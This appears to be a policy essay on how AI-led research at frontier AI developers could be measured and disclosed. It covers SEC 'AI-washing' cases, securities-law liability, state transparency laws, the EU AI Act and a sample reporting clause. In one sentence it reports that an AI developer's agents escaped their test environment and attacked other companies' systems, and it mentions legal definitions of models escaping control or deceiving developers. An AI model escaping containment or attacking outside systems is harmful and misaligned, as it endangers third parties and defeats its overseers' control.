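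The hardest problem is a company that keeps accurate records but publishes only the convenient figures. It might compute ten figures every month and announce the two that moved in the direction it wanted, or change a definition in the quarter when the old one would have looked bad. An auditor could ask for a list of every automation measure that the company's managers receive, and publish the names of the measures even if the values stay secret. The company could also commit a year ahead to which figures it will publish and how it will define them.

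The auditor should also compare the internal version of each report with the public one. METR did this in August's case and learned that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant an estimate just below 2, which checking logs would not have revealed. The comparison takes a few days, and its result can be published in a sentence or two without revealing research secrets. It works only if the company writes down its honest view somewhere, and a company that expects an auditor to read its private reports may start writing those more carefully too.

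## Securities cases over false claims about AI use

METR could study Anthropic's records because Anthropic agreed to show them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor-protection laws, can demand a company's records without its agreement and sue if they contradict what the company told its shareholders. Since 2024 it has brought several cases over AI-washing, which means misleading investors or customers about how much a product or company uses AI. The cases concern investment advice, drive-through restaurants and a shopping app rather than AI research. But two of them centered on a reported automation rate, and frontier developers now publish similar figures about themselves.

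### The cases

The SEC (2024) announced its first two settlements over false claims about AI use on 18 March 2024, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia claimed its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" (Quinn Emanuel, *The First Real Test*). According to Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update* (2024), the SEC alleged that neither firm had built or used the algorithm it promised.

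The charges included breaches of the Marketing Rule for investment advisers, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First-Ever Enforcement Actions for "AI Washing"* (2024). That rule bans advertisements containing untrue statements or factual claims that the adviser has no reasonable basis to think it could back up if the SEC asked. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Both accepted a censure without admitting or denying the allegations, Kramer Levin's *SEC Takes Action Against AI Washing* reports.

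Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system eliminated human order taking and reported rates of 95% for orders completed without intervention, according to Cooley's *SEC Charges AI Washing* (2025). The first version of Presto's own technology needed a human agent to step in on every order, and with a later version, agents still entered about 70% of orders in the second half of 2023. The SEC found that Presto had hired and trained the agents, mostly in the Philippines and India.

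Presto calculated its rate by counting orders that restaurant staff hadn't touched, even if workers abroad had typed them in. Suppose a restaurant takes 100 orders, workers abroad type in 70, and restaurant staff step in on 5. Presto's method gives 95%, although AI handled at most 30 orders alone. Presto also reported similar rates for units that ran on another supplier's AI, without disclosing that the AI wasn't its own.

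The SEC relied on two laws in its case against Presto, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025). Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act covers misstatements in the sale of securities. Section 13(a) of the Securities Exchange Act covers public companies' reports, and one of its rules requires companies to have procedures for getting those reports right. Presto settled in January 2025 without paying a penalty (Perera, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, 2025). By then it had left the Nasdaq and sold its assets to a venture capital group, and the business continued privately as Presto Phoenix (Mira, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, 2025).

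The most extreme allegations concern Albert Saniger, who founded Nate, a private start-up with an app that was supposed to complete purchases on any shopping site. The SEC accuses him of raising over $42 million through false claims about AI, including telling one investor that the automation rate was above 90% (*Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025). In a parallel criminal case, prosecutors allege that the true rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines placed orders by hand, according to The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing Related Securities Fraud* (2025).

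The SEC charged Saniger with fraud, which requires more than carelessness, so it alleges in its complaint that he "knew or recklessly disregarded" the truth. These are accusations rather than findings. Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025) count the two actions as the first AI-washing cases under the Trump administration, so enforcement continued after the change of government.

### What makes a statement illegal

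A statement can break these laws if it is false about a material fact, or misleading because it leaves one out. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information available. The laws differ in how much fault they require.

| Law | Statements covered | Who can sue | Fault required |
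|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Any, if connected with buying or selling securities | The SEC, and investors who bought or sold | Intent or recklessness |
| Securities Act, Section 17(a)(2) | Those that help someone get money by selling securities | The SEC | Carelessness |
| Exchange Act, Section 13(a) | Public companies' reports to the SEC | The SEC | None |
| Securities Act, Section 11 | The document that registers shares for public sale, which includes the prospectus | Investors who bought those shares | None for the company |

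A company can be liable for false claims about its AI use even if it makes them informally. Steinberg (2025), in *SEC Enforcement Based on Deficient Disclosure*, includes press releases and spokespeople's oral statements among the disclosures the SEC polices, and Gunderson Dettmer's *'AI-Washing'* adds social media posts and earnings calls.

A company can often avoid liability by being vague. Courts call a statement like "AI is transforming how we work" puffery, because nobody can show that it's false and courts assume that investors don't rely on it. A percentage is easier to disprove. When Pichai stopped quoting 75% and said that AI deeply influences all the code Google touches, he replaced a claim that could be disproved with logs with one that probably couldn't. He gave a sensible reason for the change, but a cautious lawyer would also have approved of it. Punishing companies only for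 precise false claims gives them a reason to make vaguer ones.

### "75% of our new code is written by AI"

If a listed company makes this claim and its own logs show 55%, the claim is false, and the remaining questions are materiality and fault.

A correct count can also mislead. In the earlier example of one engineer's week, 75% of the changes used AI, but AI wrote only 30% of the merged lines. A company that reported the 75% without saying it had counted changes would be doing much what Presto did, because most readers would assume the figure meant lines of code. The company would also mislead readers if it used the 75% to advertise its own coding tool when a rival's tool had written much of the code, which would be similar to Presto not disclosing its supplier.

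An undisclosed change of definition matters most when a company compares two figures. Suppose it reported 50% in October by counting lines, then 75% in April by counting changes, while the share of lines stayed at 50%. If it said "75%, up from 50%", investors would be led to believe that AI's share had grown by half when it hadn't grown. Both numbers would be right, but the sentence would be a half-truth, which the law treats as misleading. Google's announcement made such a comparison, but nothing public shows that the company changed its method between the two figures.

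Materiality would be the hardest part to prove. Presto's investors were buying a stake in automated ordering, so it mattered a great deal whether people took the orders. A shareholder in Google might not care whether AI wrote 50% or 75% of the code, as long as the products worked and costs stayed under control. The figure matters more at a company that mainly sells AI that writes code.

Shareholders would also have trouble proving fault. An executive who repeats a number from his staff, with no reason to doubt it, probably isn't reckless, so a suit under Rule 10b-5 would probably fail. The SEC could still act if the company had been careless and the claim had helped sell securities, or if the number appeared in a report to the SEC.

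### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, and the shares began trading two days later. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI also had law firms for a listing by September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), and any prospectus it publishes would be subject to the same rules.

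Under Section 11, buyers don't have to show that the company lied or was careless. If a bug in a dashboard materially inflated a figure in the prospectus, the company is liable even if everyone believed the number. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing they investigated reasonably. Banks such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which distributed Anthropic's prospectus, therefore have a reason to ask how a company counted its code.

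The law limits damages by counting losses only from the offering price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on the first day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the price fell to $60 by the time of a lawsuit, someone who bought at $83 could claim up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall Anthropic could attribute to other causes. Someone who paid $111.50 could claim no more than that. While the shares trade above $83, a buyer has little or nothing to claim, however wrong the prospectus is.

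The prospectus makes several claims about AI doing Anthropic's work. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* lists them:

- Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026.
- The average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average.
- Claude increasingly runs experiments, processes training data, and automates evaluations and safety audits.
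- Since April, the value of staff's Claude use, at the prices customers pay, has exceeded monthly personnel costs excluding stock-based pay.

The claim about the value of Claude use is the most carefully worded. It doesn't measure work done, and leaving out stock-based pay understates staff costs at a company that pays heavily in shares. But it states both the prices used and the exclusion, so readers can allow for them. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, a change or a set of changes. If agents made nine small changes for every large one that people wrote, "90% of contributions" could be true while people still wrote most of the lines. That is unlikely, because Anthropic's June figure of more than 80% was for lines, but the prospectus doesn't rule it out.

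The 45 is harder to explain. Anthropic's June report gave a multiple of eight for the second quarter, so the figure grew more than fivefold in one quarter, after rising by only about 40% the quarter before. Perhaps the models Anthropic introduced over the summer caused the jump. Anthropic could also have started counting code that its earlier figure left out, or averaged over a different group of engineers.

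The law doesn't require the prospectus to agree with a report from June. But the 45 compares code from 2024 and 2026, so it is sound only if Anthropic counted both years' code in the same way. If it counted merged lines for 2024 and everything its agents committed for 2026, the ratio would mislead even if both totals were exact.

Anthropic warns that outsiders haven't verified some of its operating metrics. The accountants who audit its financial statements don't vouch for the share of code written by AI. The warning probably wouldn't excuse a false number, since Section 11 makes the company liable for its own figures.

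### When a company says too little

In the SEC's other AI cases, as in these, the company claimed more AI than it had. BCLP's *Artificial Intelligence Stays in the SEC's Cross Hairs* describes one against the investment firm Rimar and another against Destiny Robotics, which raised $141,000 for a humanoid robot. A developer that faced limits on AI-led research would instead be tempted to understate how much of its research AI did.

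The law covers understatement in principle. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a company had denied that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who had sold too cheaply as a result sued. By the same logic, if a developer falsely told the public that people led nearly all its research, shareholders who sold before the truth came out could sue. They would have to show that the truth would have raised the share price, which is plausible if investors think AI-led research means faster progress.

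Silence is legally safer for a company than a false denial. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that saying nothing about a subject doesn't violate Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. A prospectus, however, must describe the material risks of buying the shares, and Section 11 applies if it leaves out something the rules require. A developer that hid the extent of its AI-led research in its prospectus could therefore face claims from buyers if that research later led to an accident, a regulator's order or a delayed product.

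Anthropic could hardly argue that its use of AI to do AI research doesn't matter to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that each Claude helps build the next, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without this.

A week after the first filing, Anthropic added a warning that it might soon reach its scaling policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic also wrote that it had failed in the past to notice a large speed-up in time. It had determined that no current model had crossed the threshold, but it was still evaluating the underlying data.

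Whether this warning could count as an understatement depends on what Anthropic knew. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived part of a suit in which shareholders alleged that Alphabet already knew of a privacy failure when it warned that such failures were possible. If Anthropic knew in November that it had crossed the threshold, "might soon" could mislead in the same way. Cotra's view that Anthropic has probably crossed it doesn't show what the company believed, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the company hides facts that undercut it.

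The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was more misleading, since it didn't reveal how close the company's private estimate was to the threshold. According to Webull, it did say that Anthropic was less confident in its judgment because its tests had begun to saturate. The November warning came much closer to the private view, so people who bought shares in the offering would struggle to argue that Anthropic hid the risk from them.

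Even a successful suit would compensate only investors. If a developer let agents run safety research that nobody understood, and a faulty model then harmed people, those people would have no claim under these laws unless they had traded the developer's shares. Shareholders might even have gained from a falsely low figure that kept regulators from intervening, at least until someone discovered the truth. A developer that gave the low figure only to a safety regulator, in confidence, might never have made a statement to investors.

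## Transparency laws: whether they could require these figures

Laws on AI safety could cover figures that securities law doesn't. Three American states have passed such laws for frontier models, and the EU has its AI Act. None of the four laws requires a company to report how much of its research AI does, but all require documents that could include such a figure. New York's regulator could probably demand the figure without a new law.

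### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue (with affiliates) was over $500 million in the previous year. They must produce three kinds of document:

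- a public framework, reviewed yearly, that describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks
- a public transparency report with each new model, which can be part of a system card and must summarize the company's risk assessments
- a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, which goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services

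A catastrophic risk is a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. Fast research isn't on the list, so AI could lead all of a company's research without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, unless this made one of those incidents more likely.

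The transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to others. A company could use its best model for research for six months before release without owing a report. The framework does cover internal use, because it must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it handles a model that gets around oversight. The quarterly summary also covers internal use, but the company must only summarize "any assessment". A company that assessed nothing that quarter would have nothing to send, although it might be breaking promises in its own framework.

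SB 53 bans AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

A false claim that AI writes 75% of a company's code probably wouldn't break this ban, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. But if a company's framework promises stricter safeguards once AI doubles the company's pace of progress, lying about being below that threshold would be lying about its compliance, which the law covers.

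Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR's public report on Anthropic is a good model for such a description because it includes a table of the evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

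### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies SB 53's definitions, document requirements, ban on false statements and redaction rules almost word for word. Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers operate nationwide.

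The differences matter for a figure on AI-led research:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Regulator's power to add reporting duties | None | Yes, by rule | Only for the contents of a registration statement |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
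| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the state's law and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The law lists examples, such as information about what happened after an incident, but the list is explicitly incomplete. The office could therefore try to require a quarterly figure for AI-led research. A developer might object in court that the share of research AI leads isn't safety information. The office could answer that oversight gets harder as AI leads more of the work. That seems to me the better argument, but no court has considered it.

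New York also requires large developers to file a registration statement listing their names, addresses and main owners. The office can decide what else goes in it, but developers only have to renew it every two years or when something material changes. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a figure filed every two years would usually be out of date.

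Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general can demand only a redacted version of the report.

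The audit covers the company's compliance with one section of the law, so the auditor has no duty to check a percentage that an executive quotes on an earnings call. But that section includes the requirements for the framework, the model reports and the quarterly summaries, as well as the ban on false statements. If legislators added an AI share to the quarterly summary, the audit would cover it without any change to the audit rules.

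### The EU

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how signatories can meet these duties, mainly by writing a safety framework and sending a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

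Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts SB 53's public reports with the EU's direct disclosure to regulators. Confidentiality is less of an obstacle in Europe because regulators must protect the trade secrets they receive and companies can leave sensitive details out of published summaries. The EU's fines are also much larger. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests for information.

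Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not reach models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, which is how American developers do much of their research. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for systemic risks. But a company could report that a model is capable of leading research without disclosing how much research it leads.

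### Four places for a figure

| Place | What a company could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public framework | How it measures AI's part in its research, and what it will do at each level | The company picks the method and can change it if it publishes a justification within 30 days |
| Model report | How much of the work on this model AI led | It arrives only when the company releases a model |
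| Confidential filing | The current share, with a breakdown | Outsiders can't see or question it |
| Audit | A check of the share against internal records | Only Illinois requires one, starting in 2028 |

A company could add a figure to its framework now, without waiting for a law to require it. That would give the figure some legal force, because all three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to leave the figure out, or to describe it so loosely that they could hardly break the promise.

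The quarterly filing suits the figure best because it already covers internal use, comes often enough to show a trend, and is confidential. In Europe, the model report would be a useful addition. The documentation the AI Act requires already covers how a company trained its model and how much computing power it used, so a question about how much of the research AI did would fit there.

### Do existing laws overlook AI research automation?

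In January 2026, Toner and colleagues wrote that early transparency mandates "do not focus on indicators of progress in AI R&D automation" and that the public depends on patchy, voluntary releases. That accurately described SB 53 and the EU's Code, the mandates they had in mind.

That conclusion is still mostly right. New York has since amended its law and Illinois has passed one, and neither text mentions AI's share of research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, came to the same conclusion about California and New York in a summer 2026 report. The institute added that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped their test environment and attacked other companies' systems. That is partly because, of the four kinds of reportable incident the laws define, three require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the fourth requires a model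 to deceive its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Under changes made since January, New York's regulator will have the power to add reporting duties and auditors in Illinois will see internal records, but neither change has yet produced a figure. Some quarterly summaries may already discuss automated research, since a company that treats it as a source of catastrophic risk would have to summarize its assessment. The public can't tell, because the summaries are exempt from public-records requests in California, New York and Illinois. California's yearly public report will give totals only for incidents.

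Two bills introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026 come closer to requiring these figures. According to the Institute for Progress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, much as state laws do. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, but only if they do so "when unprompted". Anthropic's agents usually work on requests from staff, and a company whose agents work this way could argue that it has nothing to report even if AI leads most of its research.

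METR's November report also supports Toner and colleagues' complaint, because no law required Anthropic to open its records or to let METR publish what it found.

### What people have proposed

The Institute for Progress was responding to a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It wants companies to publish much more, including:

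- how numbers of research staff and their use of AI are changing
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed
- how large and difficult the tasks given to AI are, and how often people step in, by type of task
- how far the models used internally are ahead of those the public can use

Yet it recommends against a legal mandate for these figures. It would have Congress require only that companies disclose how they manage the risks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. The hope is that employees and industry bodies will press companies to publish the rest. I doubt this will work for the least flattering figures, since each company can wait for the others to go first.

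Chan and colleagues at GovAI favour a larger role for government in their advice on confidential reports and industry-wide totals. Anthropic has called for other developers to publish measurements like its own, but doing so would be voluntary, and each company could still choose its own categories and weights.

Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give detailed information to the government and general reports to the public. If companies refused, the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel businesses to supply information. Toner and colleagues consider the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI an especially valuable indicator, and suggest measuring it partly by the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. This measure would raise the same problems of dividing credit.

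### Objections

Cost is the weakest objection to requiring these figures. Even at $500 an hour, the 150 hours needed to regrade 300 research tasks would cost $75,000, or 0.015% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Keeping records costs more, but developers already log their agents' activity and pay for their chips. The expensive measures are randomized trials and long investigations like METR's, and a law doesn't need to require either every quarter.

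The worry about premature standards is more serious. If a 2024 law had required companies to report the share of their code written by AI, they would now be filing a number that Google's chief executive calls meaningless. Toner and colleagues also warn that requirements written into law can go out of date. A legislature could avoid this by requiring "a measure of AI-led research" in the statute and letting an agency define it, as New York's rulemaking power allows. California already does something similar for the term "frontier model", as its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

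On commercial secrecy, the Institute for Progress argues that most leading companies already understand the industry's general technical trends, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs its wish for privacy. It makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs. I find this convincing if companies report a single percentage, but less so if they report a breakdown, which could show rivals which kinds of research a company's agents now do well.

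Industry-wide figures give companies limited confidentiality, because so few companies are large enough to be included. Suppose three developers file, and the government publishes a simple average of 30%. A developer at 26% can work out that the other two average 32%. With only two developers, each would learn the other's figure exactly. The agency could publish a range instead, such as "between a quarter and a half", and the public would learn almost as much.

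Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants with government experience raised another objection. Companies have been fairly willing to share information informally, and a strict legal duty could lead them to pass every answer through their lawyers. A narrow duty covering one or two figures would do less damage than a long questionnaire, but officials might still lose some candid conversations.

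### Figures that inform and figures that trigger limits

A figure that only informs people can be rough. If a legislator wants to know whether AI leads a tenth, a quarter or most of the research at the top companies, it hardly matters whether Anthropic's 26% should have been 20% or 33%. Companies could use different methods, as long as each used the same method each time and explained it.

A law that limited the figure, rather than only requiring developers to report it, would have to fix the definition, the weights and the grader, since a company that could choose them could choose its result. Suppose a law banned developers from letting AI lead more than half of their research. Under the rough model used earlier for Anthropic's index, a grader who was stricter by a tenth of a level would measure a true 55% as 47%, and the company could legally carry on.

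A limit would also give companies a reason to understate AI's role. They could have managers approve more of the agents' work, leave some agents unlogged, or credit agents' ideas to staff, so the rule would have to guard mainly against understatement.

An outsider would also have to be able to check the figure without relying on the company's goodwill. This rules out acceleration for now, although it is closest to what people fear. METR studied Anthropic's records for 11 weeks, and its staff's estimates still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. A ban that took effect at 2 times the old pace would probably be fought in court, with respectable experts on both sides.

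The current fines are also too small to enforce a limit. Illinois and New York can impose up to $3 million for a repeated violation, and Anthropic's share offering raised about 27,000 times as much. A company could easily pay the fine rather than lose months of progress, so enforcing a limit would require penalties closer to the EU's or the power to stop the work.

The Institute for Progress would set thresholds for research activities that are likely to pose severe risks, rather than for the share of work AI does. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and chips to safety research or to getting existing AI into wider use. An activity is often easier to check than a percentage. For example, a law could forbid agents from starting a training run above a certain size unless a named person had written down the reasons. Chip records would show whether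 the run happened, though an auditor would still have to find out whether the named person understood it.

### A sample clause

A legislature that wanted one comparable figure could add something like this to the quarterly filing:

1. Definition. "AI-led work" means research or engineering on AI models in which an AI system did most of a task from a general request. Permission to continue, or approval of a finished result, does not make a task human-led. A developer shall include work by affiliates and contractors and work done with other companies' models.
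2. Breakdown. The developer shall report AI-led work as a percentage of all such work, for each category on the agency's task list, and separately for safety research. It shall weight each task by the hours that a skilled person would need without AI, using the agency's method.
3. Frequency. The developer shall file within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If the agency changes its method, the developer shall recalculate the previous four quarters.
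4. Verification. The developer shall keep its agent logs and records of computing power for five years. Each year an independent auditor shall rate 300 tasks chosen at random after the quarter has closed, and compare the logs with computing records and payments to contractors.

We can test this on a company with 1,000 research tasks in a quarter, each of which would take a skilled person ten hours. AI leads 400 of them, so the true figure is 40%.

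The company adds pauses to 300 of the 400 tasks, so that its agents stop after each stage and wait for someone to type "yes". It calls these tasks collaborations and reports 10%. The clause disregards permission to continue, so the auditor's sample would still give about 40%, give or take 5 or 6 points. The company could still lower the figure a little if staff gave small but genuine instructions, such as telling the agent to use a smaller model. Graders would then have to judge who did most of the task, and slightly strict grading could lower the figure from 40% to about 33%. That difference would be tolerable if the figure were only for information, but not if it triggered a limit at 35%.

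A company whose AI leads 400 of 1,000 tasks could lower the reported share from 40% to 18% by dividing each of the 600 human-led tasks into three. Weighting tasks by hours prevents this, because the human-led work still counts as 6,000 hours and the AI-led work as 4,000. However, the weights depend on estimates, which can differ by a factor of 2.5 from one AI model to another. An error that affects every task equally cancels out of the percentage. But a method that halved the hours for AI-led tasks alone would report 2,000 hours out of 8,000, or 25%, so the agency has to choose the method.

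A company could lower its reported share by paying a contractor to run 300 of its AI-led tasks and reporting only the remaining 100 out of 700, or 14%. The clause counts contractors' work, but the contractor's chips won't appear on the developer's electricity or cloud bills, so the auditor has to look for payments to the contractor. The clause fails if the company buys a finished training method from an independent start-up whose agents developed it. The start-up might be too small for any of the state laws to cover, and the purchase would look like an ordinary software license. Extending the clause to every supplier would burden thousands of small companies, so a legislature would probably accept this gap at first and ask large developers to list the training methods they buy.
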